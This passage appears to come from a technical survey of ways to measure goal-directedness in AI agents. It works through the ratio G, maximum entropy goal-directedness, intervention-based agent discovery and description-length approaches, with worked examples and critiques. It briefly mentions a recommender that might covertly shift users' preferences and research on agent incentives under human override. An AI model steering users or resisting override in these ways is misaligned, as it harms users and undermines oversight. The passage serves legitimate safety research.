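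Percentages also depend on the arbitrary choice of zero. If the rooms are worth 10 and 9, a robot in the worse room earns 90% of the maximum. If we subtract 9 from both, it earns 0%, although its preferences are the same. Xu and Rivera instead use a margin ε below the best possible reward. This avoids the problem but still depends on the scale of the rewards.

### Experiments on generated environments

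To test the measure, Xu and his co-authors generated 10,000 deterministic environments with ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9. In every state, at least one action left the agent where it was. For half of the environments, they drew sparse rewards and computed an optimal policy. For the other half, they drew a policy at random. They then trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of policy apart without seeing any rewards.

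The classifiers received several sets of features. One was the policy and a full description of the environment. Another was how long the policy took to enter a loop from each starting state, and the length of that loop. A fixed policy always ends up in a loop if the environment is deterministic and has finitely many states. Optimal policies were expected to travel to a rewarding area first and then circle there. The last set came from the power-seeking theorems and consisted of the number of states in which the policy stayed put and the number of next states available along its route.

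Staying put was the most predictive feature, followed by the number of available next states and then the distance to a loop. Optimal policies stayed put less often and passed through states with more options. In the two-room house, for example, with rewards on transitions and γ = 0.9, an optimal robot stays put in an average of 0.74 of the two rooms, compared with 1 room for an arbitrary policy. Combining features improved accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features.

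Xu and Rivera take these results as evidence that the measure is connected to power-seeking and other properties expected of goal-directed agents, which seems too strong. The labels distinguished optimal policies from random ones, and they chose some of the features because theorems about optimal policies had suggested them. The experiment confirms that optimal policies in these environments have roughly the features that theory predicts. The results would have been the same whether or not optimality for a random reward is a good definition of having a goal.

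The results also depended on the structure of the environments. Policies were harder to classify when each action led to a random mixture of all the states. Across 10,000 reward functions drawn for environments of this kind, the most common optimal policy appeared only one to three times. The paper concluded that the optimal policies were spread roughly uniformly, and greater sparsity made no difference. This is probably because, when every action can lead almost anywhere, the choice of action has little effect on the future, so the agent might as well take the largest immediate reward. This is close to the case of γ = 0, where every policy scores 1.

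However, this check could have missed fairly large differences. If these environments also had ten states and four actions, a policy would need a score of about 105 to appear once, on average, in 10,000 draws. The result rules out the possibility that a few policies are optimal for a large share of reward functions, but many policies could still have scores of 5 or 10.

The classifiers failed to separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for uniform rewards. Xu, Ngo and Soto found this a little surprising, because the classifiers could distinguish each kind from random policies. But the USS and URS scores were approximately equal in these environments, so their ratio was close to 1 and there was little for a classifier to learn. Under USS, half of the transitions have rewards on average, which isn't very sparse. Without a more complex environment or a better classifier, they expected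 to detect only extreme differences, such as between rewards with no sparsity and rewards that are zero on 39 out of 40 transitions.

*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) later used similar loop features for a different purpose, to study failure in agents that learn to reach any specified cell of a grid. It follows each trained agent's policy from every starting cell to see whether the agent reaches the goal or gets stuck in a loop elsewhere. Because the goal is known, a loop away from it is clearly a failure. If the goal were unknown, an agent stuck in a corner would look the same as one that had reached the place it prefers.

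### Taxi policies

Xu and Rivera then moved to Taxi, a small game from OpenAI's Gym in which a taxi picks up a passenger and delivers them to a destination. It has 500 states and six actions. They considered it too complex for the exact methods that find optimal policies in small environments, so they used training to get near-optimal ones. They trained 50 policies for 10,000 episodes each with random rewards on every state, and another 50 with random rewards on only 1% of states. They used these policies to train an ensemble of 40 classifiers, each a neural network that uses the connections between states.

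This time the classifiers could separate sparse from uniform rewards, and with enough training the loss on held-out policies fell below 0.2. A classifier that always answers 50% would have a loss of 0.69. The later tests, however, used any classifier with a loss below 0.6, a cutoff only a little better than guessing.

Xu and Rivera next gave the classifiers policies of other kinds, including ones trained on the game's normal rewards: 20 points for a delivery, −10 for an illegal pickup or drop-off and −1 for every other step. The classifier that compared URS with UPS rated these as strongly URS, as they had hoped. But the classifier that compared USS with URS also rated them as URS, even though a large reward for one event is fairly sparse. Xu and Rivera suggest this is because a delivery can happen only once, whereas a taxi with sparse rewards on states can collect the same reward repeatedly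 by circling or staying put.

They also altered trained policies by selecting each state where the taxi stayed put with 50% probability and making the taxi move there instead. They had expected near-optimal policies to prefer staying in high-reward states, but the altered policies looked even more like URS policies than the originals did.

The classifiers failed another test more clearly. The authors changed 70 to 80 actions in trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops and no assignment of values to final states could make the policy optimal, in the sense of Wentworth's theorem. The classifiers gave the altered policies roughly the same scores. The authors then swapped the actions in pairs throughout each policy, so that the taxi drove south instead of north and east instead of west, but stayed put in the same states. The scores still didn't change. A taxi that consistently drives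 the wrong way can hardly be pursuing the same goal equally well, and the authors regard this as strong evidence that the classifiers were measuring something like how often a policy stays put.

Xu and Rivera respond partly by questioning Wentworth's criterion, under which the value of an action should equal the value of the best next action if the agent cares only about the distant future. They found that the gap between these two values grew as a taxi trained on the normal rewards. But those rewards include −1 for nearly every step, and Wentworth's theorem assumes no rewards along the way. A value table initialized to zeros satisfies his condition perfectly before the taxi has learned anything, so the gap should grow as the taxi learns about the penalties. The comparison therefore isn't evidence against the criterion, and it doesn't explain why reversing the taxi's directions made no difference.

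The paper reports the Taxi experiments in an appendix and describes them as inconclusive. They still show why a classifier with a low loss is not enough. The classifier may have learned a shortcut that separates the policies in its training set, and only policies built to break that shortcut can reveal it.

### A test on a language model

Nobody can draw random policies or list all the states for a language model. Xu and Rivera instead fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model Meta released in 2023, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained one version with a dense loss, which measures how badly the model predicts every token (a short piece of text) in the sequence, and another with a sparse loss, which measures this for one randomly chosen token. They then trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart from their activations, the numbers the network computes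 as it processes text.

To test whether the classifier generalised, they fine-tuned more models on another mathematics dataset, using one token, ten tokens or all of them. The classifier rated the one-token models as the most likely to be sparse, then the ten-token models, then the dense ones. A classifier trained on ten-token models also placed one-token models further towards the sparse end, although its training data included none. The reported accuracy for the dense loss was above 70%.

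They also tried a model trained by direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse responses. They count its training signal as sparse because each judgement covers a whole text. The classifier also labelled it sparse, with about 66% accuracy, a result they describe as preliminary and tentative.

These results support the claim that the density of a training signal can be detected in the trained model, but it is much less clear that they have anything to do with goals. In a grid world, putting rewards on five states out of 500 changes which places are worth going to, and an agent may have to plan a long way ahead to reach them. But dropping tokens from the loss doesn't change what the model should do. If an answer has 100 tokens, the dense loss is the average of 100 prediction errors, and the one-token loss is one of those errors picked at random. The one-token loss equals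 the dense loss when averaged over the random picks, so both versions of the model train towards the same objective, but the one-token version gets a noisier signal.

The classifier may be detecting only that noise. An investigator could check by training another model on every token while adding random noise to its updates. If the classifier also labelled that model sparse, its output would reflect the training process rather than goals. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that their classifier may have picked up peculiarities of the fine-tuning, and that they haven't shown it works on other kinds of model.

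Using the density of the training signal as the label for goal-directedness also risks circularity. Xu and Rivera speculate that dense training signals, such as those in ordinary language-model training, might produce capable systems that aren't goal-directed. That would be an important finding, but nobody can test it with a measure that relies on this label. They make a similar point when they warn against assuming that policies trained in a certain way are goal-directed, since that is the hypothesis under test.

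Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise the language-model test for equating sparsity with goal-directedness. They add that neither classifiers of this kind nor behavioural measures can easily distinguish a goal from a more detailed version of it, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin. This second objection has less force against the ratio G, which sums over all reward functions and isn't meant to identify which one the agent has. The objection still applies to attempts to identify the agent's goal, which G can't be used for.

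LLaMA-2-7B is an old model, so these experiments provide little evidence about current ones. Researchers have since tried other approaches on frontier models. For example, Anthropic has studied whether models' failures look like consistent pursuit of a wrong objective or like unpredictable, self-undermining behaviour.

### Whether serving many rewards amounts to having a goal

Xu and Rivera justify the measure by saying that a goal-directed policy should do well on many reward functions, which would show that it can generalise across tasks. They also connect it to retargetability, but a retargetable agent changes its policy when its reward changes, whereas G describes a single fixed policy. In the two-room house, settling in the kitchen is optimal for every reward function that favours the kitchen and for none that favours the hall. A robot with that policy scores 2 even if it would still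 settle in the kitchen after its reward was changed to favour the hall.

A policy can also score well with no goal behind it. Suppose the kitchen floor is lower than the hall floor, and somebody puts a ball in the house. The ball rolls into the kitchen and stays there, so it also scores 2, the highest score any policy gets with rewards on states. The score correctly compares URS with UPS, but neither produced the ball's behaviour, and a likelihood ratio can strongly favour one of two hypotheses when both are false.

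Conversely, an agent with a clear goal can score badly. A guard robot that should stay in whichever room it is in has a simple goal, described exactly by a reward of 1 for each step it stays. With rewards on transitions and γ = 0.9, the guard's policy scores 0.12, far below the average for arbitrary policies. The score is low because few random reward functions favour standing still in both rooms, even though the guard's designer chose its reward deliberately.

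*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) develops a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which starts from a particular goal instead of counting how many goals a policy serves. In one experiment, the goal is to reach a region four squares long, and the optimal policy always heads for the nearer part. The policy scores higher for the goal of reaching that part than for the goal of reaching the whole region. It does equally well on both goals, but fewer policies do well on the narrower one, so success on it is stronger evidence of goal-directedness.

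G partly accounts for this because URS picks at random among the optimal policies, so a reward function that a thousand policies maximise adds only a thousandth of its probability to each. But G then averages over all the reward functions that could have been drawn, including those unrelated to the agent. A single reward function explains the guard robot's behaviour perfectly, yet it adds almost nothing to the robot's score.

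## Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

An investigator who already suspects what an agent wants can test that one goal instead of averaging over random reward functions. The test measures how much better the goal predicts the agent's actions than random guessing does. Matt MacDermott, James Fox, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt proposed one such measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* to make Dennett's intentional stance precise.

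### The score for a mouse looking for cheese

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be to its left or its right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it goes either left or right. Suppose it goes to the cheese 80% of the time.

The investigator first chooses a utility function, here +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The mouse's expected utility is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The paper mistakenly labels this policy 0.8, its probability of success, but the error doesn't affect the score.

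Next, for each achievable expected utility, the investigator finds the most random policy that reaches it. Randomness here means entropy, −Σ p·ln p, where p is the probability of each action. Entropy is 0 when the action is certain and 0.69 for a fair coin. A mouse could reach an expected utility of 0.6 by going to the cheese always when the cheese is on the left and 60% of the time when it is on the right, for an average entropy of 0.34. Going to the cheese 80% of the time on both sides also reaches 0.6, with an entropy of 0.50, the highest of any policy that reaches 0.6.

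The investigator then picks whichever of these policies best predicts the mouse's behaviour, scoring each by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. The policy that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2 = −0.50. A 70% policy would score −0.53 and a 90% policy −0.54, so 80% is best.

Finally, the investigator subtracts the result for uniform guessing, which is ln ½ = −0.69. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. Mice with other habits get these scores:

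| Chance of going to the cheese | Expected utility | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 |

Without the second step, the score would have nothing to do with cheese. If the investigator could use any policy as the prediction, the best one would be the mouse's own policy, and a mouse that always turned left would get the top score. By using the most random policy, the investigator assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does at getting cheese. The investigator considers every level of expected utility, not only the highest, so that a clumsy agent can count as partly goal-directed.

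MacDermott and his co-authors interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. A score of 0.19 per run adds up to about 3.9 over 20 runs, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 47. Over the same 20 runs, a mouse that always went to the cheese would produce a ratio of about a million.

An investigator who has only a record of runs can estimate the score from averages over those runs. The paper calls this estimate unbiased, which is true only if the investigator chose the predicting policy beforehand. If they fit the policy to the same runs, the estimate is too high on average. For example, a mouse that decides by coin toss has a true score of 0, but after ten runs its estimated score averages 0.05 and has an 11% chance of being 0.19 or more. The error shrinks toward zero as the number of runs grows.

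### The Boltzmann choice rule

For a single decision, the most random policies all follow the Boltzmann choice rule, a model in which an agent chooses better options more often:

P(a) = exp(β·EU(a)) / Σ exp(β·EU(b))

EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The parameter β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. When β = 0, the agent chooses uniformly at random, and when β is large, it almost always takes the best action. If β is negative, the agent favours worse actions. For the mouse, the two actions differ by 2 units of utility, so the odds of going to the cheese are exp(2β) to 1. Odds of 4 to 1 require β = ln 2, or about 0.69.

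When an agent makes several decisions, the rule must account for what each action makes possible later. In a deterministic Markov decision process, the most random policy gives each complete run a probability proportional to exp(β × total utility). Suppose a robot goes to the kitchen or the hall and then presses one of two buttons there. Both kitchen buttons earn 1, but only one hall button does; the other earns 0. If β = ln 4, the three successful runs each have weight 4 and the unsuccessful one has weight 1, so the robot goes to the kitchen with probability 8/13, or 62%. It could earn 1 in either room, but it favours the kitchen because either button there succeeds.

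This example also shows why success at an easy task earns a low score. The best prediction for a robot that always earns the 1 gives each of the three successful runs a probability of 1/3, compared with 1/4 under uniform guessing, so the robot's score is ln(4/3) = 0.29. If only one of the four possible runs were successful, a robot that always succeeded would score ln 4 = 1.39.

In a Markov decision process, policies with the same expected utility get the same score for a fixed goal. A mouse that always finds the cheese when it is on the left and finds it 60% of the time when it is on the right scores 0.19, the same as a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time on both sides. For a known goal, MEG therefore measures performance, converted into the amount of evidence it provides.

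To compute the score, an investigator can start with any β and work backwards from the last step to find the corresponding policy. If the agent's expected utility is higher than this policy's, the investigator raises β, and if it is lower, they reduce β. For the mouse, starting at β = 0 and adding the difference in expected utility each time gives β values of 0.60, 0.66 and 0.68, which converge to 0.69. There is only one peak, so the search can't settle on the wrong value. If the mouse always finds the cheese, β increases without limit while the score approaches 0.69.

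### What the score guarantees

The score doesn't change if the investigator replaces the utility function u with a·u + b, for any b and any nonzero a. By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, preferences determine u only up to changes of this form with positive a, so the score does not depend on anything the preferences leave undetermined.

An older method, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from behaviour. If an investigator plugs in a known utility function instead, the score depends on the scale of the utilities, because the method keeps β at 1. For the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the score would be 0.166 after subtracting the result for uniform guessing. Doubling the payoffs to +2 and −2 would change it to −0.125, because the model would predict that the mouse succeeds 98% of the time. MEG avoids this problem because halving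 β cancels the doubling.

A uniformly random policy gets the lowest possible score, 0. The highest possible score is the sum, over all decisions, of the natural logarithm of the number of available actions. For ten decisions with four actions each, that is 10 × ln 4, or about 13.9. An agent reaches the maximum if it follows a task's only optimal policy or its only worst one. As with the ratio G, an investigator can't compare scores from tasks of different sizes without adjusting for the different maximums.

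An agent also scores 0 for any goal it can't affect. If the cheese is behind glass, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random of these policies is uniform guessing, so subtracting the result for uniform guessing leaves 0.

The remaining theorem concerns means and ends. If an agent's decisions affect a target T only through some variables S, the agent scores at least as high for goals about S as for goals about T. The proof converts any utility function over T into one over S. For example, suppose a robot has a 90% chance of a full battery if it reaches a charging dock and a 10% chance if it misses it. Assigning utility 1 to a full battery and 0 to anything less is then equivalent to assigning 0.9 to reaching the dock and 0.1 to missing it.

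The paper calls such intermediate goals pseudo-terminal, because the agent behaves as if it wanted them for their own sake. An agent working towards something next week must also score well on some goal about the state of the world tomorrow, so an investigator doesn't have to wait for the outcome of the distant goal.

The condition that S carries the whole effect matters. Whether the mouse gets the cheese depends on both its final position and the cheese's location. A mouse that always finds the cheese ends up on the left and on the right equally often. It scores 0.69 for getting cheese and 0 for any goal that concerns only its position.

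### When the investigator doesn't know the goal

An investigator may suspect that a system is pursuing a goal without knowing which one. The paper's example is a content recommender that might be trying to influence its users' preferences in an unknown direction. The investigator then chooses the target variables, computes the score for every utility function over them, and takes the highest score.

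Suppose a mouse can leave through exits A, B and C, and the cheese is at A. The mouse leaves through A 80% of the time, through B 19% and through C 1%. If the investigator assumes that only the cheese matters to the mouse, the best prediction is 80%, 10% and 10%, which gives a score of 0.46. If they allow any utility function over the exits, utilities of 1, 0.67 and 0 predict the mouse's behaviour exactly and give a score of 0.56. The higher score agrees with the theorem about means and ends, because the choice of exit determines whether the mouse gets the cheese.

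For larger problems, MacDermott and his co-authors represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it together with β. This search can get stuck on a suboptimal utility function, so its result is a lower bound on the true score.

### Experiments in CliffWorld

The paper tests both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff that runs along the top row. On each move, with probability 0.3, wind also pushes it up one square. The goal square is worth +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

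The first experiment adds noise to a good policy. With probability ε, the agent takes a random action instead of the one the policy recommends. The table gives part of the results:

| ε | Score for the true reward | Highest score found for any reward on squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

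Both scores fall towards zero as the noise increases, as the authors expected. The gap between the columns at ε = 0.1 is more surprising. The agent still follows a good policy nine times out of ten, but the true reward accounts for less than a tenth of what some other reward can predict. One possible reason is that the agent loses 10 points when it slips near the cliff. The score for a fixed reward depends only on the agent's expected total, and occasional falls could lower that total to a level that a much more random policy can reach. An investigator who tested only the true reward might wrongly conclude that this agent was close to aimless.

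In the second experiment, the agent follows an optimal policy and the goal region grows from one square to four:

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true reward | Highest score found for any reward on squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The authors conclude that the score for the true reward decreases as the task gets easier, because more policies succeed. The score does fall up to three squares, but it rises again at four. Enlarging the region also changes the rewards of the squares it covers, so difficulty may not be the only thing that varied. The scores in the right-hand column stay high because they also include the narrower goal of reaching only the nearest squares.

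The first row shows that the search can miss the highest-scoring reward. The highest score over all rewards must be at least as high as the true reward's, since the true reward is one of the candidates. Yet the search found 34.3 on average, compared with 37.8 for the true reward. The shortfall is about 9% in this small grid, and nobody would have noticed it without knowing the true reward. The paper acknowledges that the method may be intractable for large problems. It also requires an environment in which the investigator can run other policies, so recordings of the agent are not enough.

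### What a high or low score can hide

A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that goes to it 80% of the time. The score doesn't change when the utility function is multiplied by a negative number, even though this reverses the preferences. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem allows only positive multipliers for that reason. MacDermott and his co-authors defend their choice by arguing that a very bad result is as unlikely to be an accident as a very good one. They also suggest a simple fix, making the score negative whenever the agent does worse than random, which would distinguish a mouse that seeks the cheese from one that avoids it.

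The choice of target variables can make the score too high or too low. Shah's construction gives any deterministic policy the maximum score if the target is its own actions. The paper therefore advises against computing a language model's score for goals about the text it produces. An agent scores low if the investigator leaves out the variable it cares about. For example, a robot that goes to whichever room its owner names would score 0 for goals about rooms alone if the owner named each room equally often. It would get the maximum score if the investigator also included the owner's instruction among the targets.

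Rajcic and Søgaard object that the definition confuses wanting something with being able to get it. If the grid contains no cheese, they argue, every way of moving is optimal, so any agent counts as pursuing any goal it cannot affect. This seems too strong, because the score in that case is 0. They acknowledge this in a footnote but add that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. A better reading is that behaviour then provides no evidence about the goal. The score still can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese it cannot reach from one that doesn't care about it, since both score 0.

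*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for limited ability more directly, by comparing an agent's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its capabilities. An agent scores 1 if it makes full use of them, even if it performs poorly, and 0 if it does no better than chance. If it does worse than chance, its score is negative, as in the signed version of MEG. The drawback is that the investigator has to measure the agent's capabilities separately.

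Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that compete for the same cheese and choose at the same time. They argue that the measurement is intractable because each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. But an investigator who knows how the second mouse behaves can treat it as part of the first mouse's environment and compute the score as usual. This method can't show how the first mouse would respond to a different rival.

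The more general problem is that the score covers only the situations the agent actually meets. A clockwork mouse that always goes right scores 0.69 if the cheese is always on the right, as much as a mouse that follows the smell of the cheese. The clockwork mouse scores 0.37 if the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and 0 if it is there half of the time. The other mouse scores 0.69 in all three cases. Two agents that differ only in their first move can also get very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the environment.

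### Changing what actions lead to

If an investigator moves the cheese, the clockwork mouse won't change its path. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as something that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is very good at stopping the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

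Their worked example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. It ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. Going right therefore leads to the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. The investigator can change either number:

| p | q | Chance of cheese after going right | Chance of cheese after going left |
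|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants cheese and knows the numbers should go left in the two middle rows and right in the others, while a clockwork mouse goes right in all four. The mouse needs a way to learn about the change, such as repeated trials before the investigator records its choice. If the investigator secretly moved the cheese for a single trial, even a very determined mouse would go the wrong way.

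The test can also separate ends from means, which MEG cannot do for pseudo-terminal goals. To find out whether the mouse values being on the right for its own sake, the investigator makes the chance of cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it wanted a particular position only as a way to get cheese. The investigator also checks that the mouse stops adapting when its choice has no effect on anything, because a mouse that still adapted would be responding for some reason other than the effects of its choice.

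Kenton and colleagues turn these checks into an algorithm that varies one feature of the system at a time while holding the others fixed. They prove that the algorithm correctly identifies the decisions and the goals they serve, but only under strong assumptions: agents respond optimally to every change and break ties in a fixed way, and the investigator can make each part of the system behave in any way. Few real experiments would meet these conditions, although a computer simulation might come close.

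Some of the results are awkward. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat doesn't change its behaviour, so it doesn't count as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its designers together do count as one. Similarly, most policies trained by reinforcement learning are fixed after training and generally won't adapt if their actions have new consequences, but training with those consequences would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight into where simple agents get their goals. It is less helpful for predicting what a finished system will do, because a fixed policy may still pursue a goal competently in many situations that its training covered.

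MacDermott and his co-authors criticise the method for requiring the investigator to label some variables as mechanisms, such as p and q, and others as ordinary events. The same mouse counts as an agent in a model with these labels but not in one without them, whereas its MEG is the same in both. The method also gives only a yes or no, with no intermediate score for a mouse that adapts only partly. They concede that their own score doesn't necessarily carry over to new situations. They suggest also computing it under interventions, but leave this to future work. For the clockwork mouse, the investigator could simply put the cheese on each side equally often, and the mouse's score would drop to 0.

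We still need to restrict the possible goals when we use interventions. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) uses the same kind of causal model to decide when a group counts as one agent. It notes that every variable is an agent if its utility function is allowed to be constant, because all behaviour is then optimal. MEG gives a constant utility function a score of 0, which seems more sensible.

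### Uses since 2025

Later work has mostly borrowed ideas from MEG without computing the score. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which analyses an agent's incentives when humans can override it, addresses the worry that goals are merely an observer's interpretation. It replies that formal measures like MEG make the interpretation explicit and relate it to particular candidate goals. This fairly describes what MEG adds to Dennett, but it doesn't show that any given system would score highly. For language-model agents, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports simpler statistics, such as the share of actions that are optimal.

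Brown and Young (2026) made more substantial use of the Boltzmann choice rule in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, with one goal object at a time. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, 100 times for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. The training did not determine how the agents should choose between two unfamiliar objects, so their choices could have been erratic.

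If the rule holds, an investigator can give each object a score such that the difference between two scores determines how often the agent picks one over the other. Suppose an agent picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1 in each case, so the odds of picking A over C should be 16 to 1, or about 94%. An agent that picked A over C only 60% of the time would still have a consistent order of preference, but no set of scores would fit all three percentages.

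Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the data and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the agents had fairly stable preferences, though it tests only the direction of each preference, so the agent with 60% in the example could pass. Some of the errors may be near ties. An agent whose true preference is 52 to 48 will pick the less preferred object more often in about three out of ten sets of 100 trials. The predictions could have failed, because Brown and Young used only 24 scores per agent to summarise its choices between 276 pairs.

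## Charging a price for complicated goals

Brown and Young's scores were informative because there were few of them compared with the choices they explained. More generally, an investigator can accept a goal as an explanation only if stating it takes less information than listing the behaviour. This rule allows any goal over any outcome space but penalizes length, which puts invented utility functions at a disadvantage. Sparse rewards, as in uniform sparsity sampling, are a rough substitute for this penalty.

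### Listing the behaviour or stating the goal

Suppose a robot can be in any of 100 states and has four possible actions in each. Naming one of four actions takes 2 bits, so listing a policy, which picks an action for every state, takes 200 bits. Most policies have no much shorter description. There are 2²⁰⁰ policies and fewer than 2¹⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 190 bits, so fewer than one policy in 1,024 has a description that saves more than 10 bits.

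Now suppose the robot always takes the quickest route to state 37. Specifying that goal among 100 states takes about 7 bits. The investigator also needs a planner, a program that works out the best action in each state from the goal and a map. If the planner takes 100 bits and the investigator already has the map, the goal explanation takes about 107 bits, which is shorter than the list.

A 300-bit planner would make the goal-based description longer than the list here, but the planner's length stays the same as the environment grows. With 10,000 states, the list would take 20,000 bits, while the goal and planner together would take only about 313. Shah's made-up utility function never gives a shorter description than the list, because it has to encode the policy's action in every state. That takes as many bits as the list, and the planner adds more.

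Errors add to the price. The investigator has to state how many there are (about 7 bits), in which states they occur, and which of the three wrong actions the robot takes in each. With the 100-bit planner, the totals are:

| Errors in 100 states | Bits to describe the errors | Total for the goal explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 114 |
| 1 | 15 | 122 |
| 5 | 41 | 148 |
| 10 | 66 | 173 |
| 16 | 92 | 199 |
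| 20 | 107 | 214 |

The goal explanation is preferred if the robot makes at most 16 errors. A robot choosing actions at random would make about 75.

Ties also add bits. If two actions are equally quick in a state, the goal doesn't determine which one the robot takes, so the investigator needs another bit to specify it. With 50 such states, describing the behavior of even an errorless robot takes 164 bits.

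### Optimisation in bits

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses bits to measure how hard it would be to reach a result by chance. The investigator counts the outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it achieved, then divides by the number of possible outcomes. Optimisation power is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of this fraction. An outcome among the best 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

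Measuring an agent's optimisation in bits requires knowing its preferences. Suppose 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence. A mind that wanted exactly this sequence would have exerted 30 bits of optimisation, but specifying what it wanted also takes 30 bits. Yudkowsky therefore requires that stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the whole description of what happens.

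He also requires that no description without the goal be better. If a coin always lands heads, saying "it wants to land heads" adds nothing. On his account, a goal is the better explanation when an observer can predict where a system will end up but not the steps it will take to get there.

A commenter on the post objected that a result of 10 bits can even be evidence against an optimiser. If any optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of only 10 suggests that none is present. The investigator should instead compare how probable the result is with and without an optimiser.

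The number of bits also depends on what would have happened anyway. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) assumes a default distribution over outcomes, such as the one expected if the agent did nothing. A ball that rolls to the lowest of 1,024 places on a slope scores 10 bits if all the places are equally likely by default, but 0 if the default includes gravity.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make the comparison that the commenter asked for. They describe a system either as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which pursues a goal. Starting from even odds, they apply Bayes' rule:

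P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the average probability of the behaviour across all the agents considered, and M_d is the same average across devices. In the general version, a goal or device with an ℓ-bit description gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its weight. A probability of P corresponds to a description of log₂(1/P) bits, so an explanation that is 10 bits shorter is 1,024 times as probable.

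In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. Six kinds of cell and four moves give 24 situations, and the device may have a different habit in each. The model initially gives each move in a situation a probability of 1/4. If the device has made the same move all n times it has been in a situation, the probability that it repeats that move is (n + 1)/(n + 4). Ten identical moves in one situation therefore take about 8 bits to encode, compared with 20 bits if each move is listed separately.

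An agent wants to reach one of the balloons, each with prior probability 1/4. It makes an optimal move with probability 1 − ε, and Orseau and his co-authors average over all values of ε. If there is always a single best move and the agent makes k errors in T moves, the probability of its behaviour given its goal is

1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k) × 3ᵏ]

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose which k moves are errors. With T = 100, this gives exactly the error prices in the table above.

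The paper reports natural logarithms, which convert to these numbers of bits:

| Trajectory | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| turns whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 |
| goes straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
| heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 93 | 44 |
| moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

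The direct route favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The slow route favours an agent by almost 100,000 to 1 because its record is longer and the balloon was hard to reach.

The change of mind counts as agency only because the model allows goals to change. The agent switches goals at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), so a switch at step 20 takes about 6 bits to encode. If the agent had to keep one goal throughout, the same trajectory would take 133 bits and look like a device's. An investigator who leaves a common feature of real agents out of the model can therefore be very confident in a wrong answer.

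The random trajectory matters most for telling goals from near-random behaviour. The method gives a 92% probability that it came from a device, although neither of the two explanations takes fewer than the 200 bits needed to list the 100 moves. The probability is high because the method considers only those two explanations. If the investigator added pure chance as a third, with an equal prior, pure chance would get about 95%.

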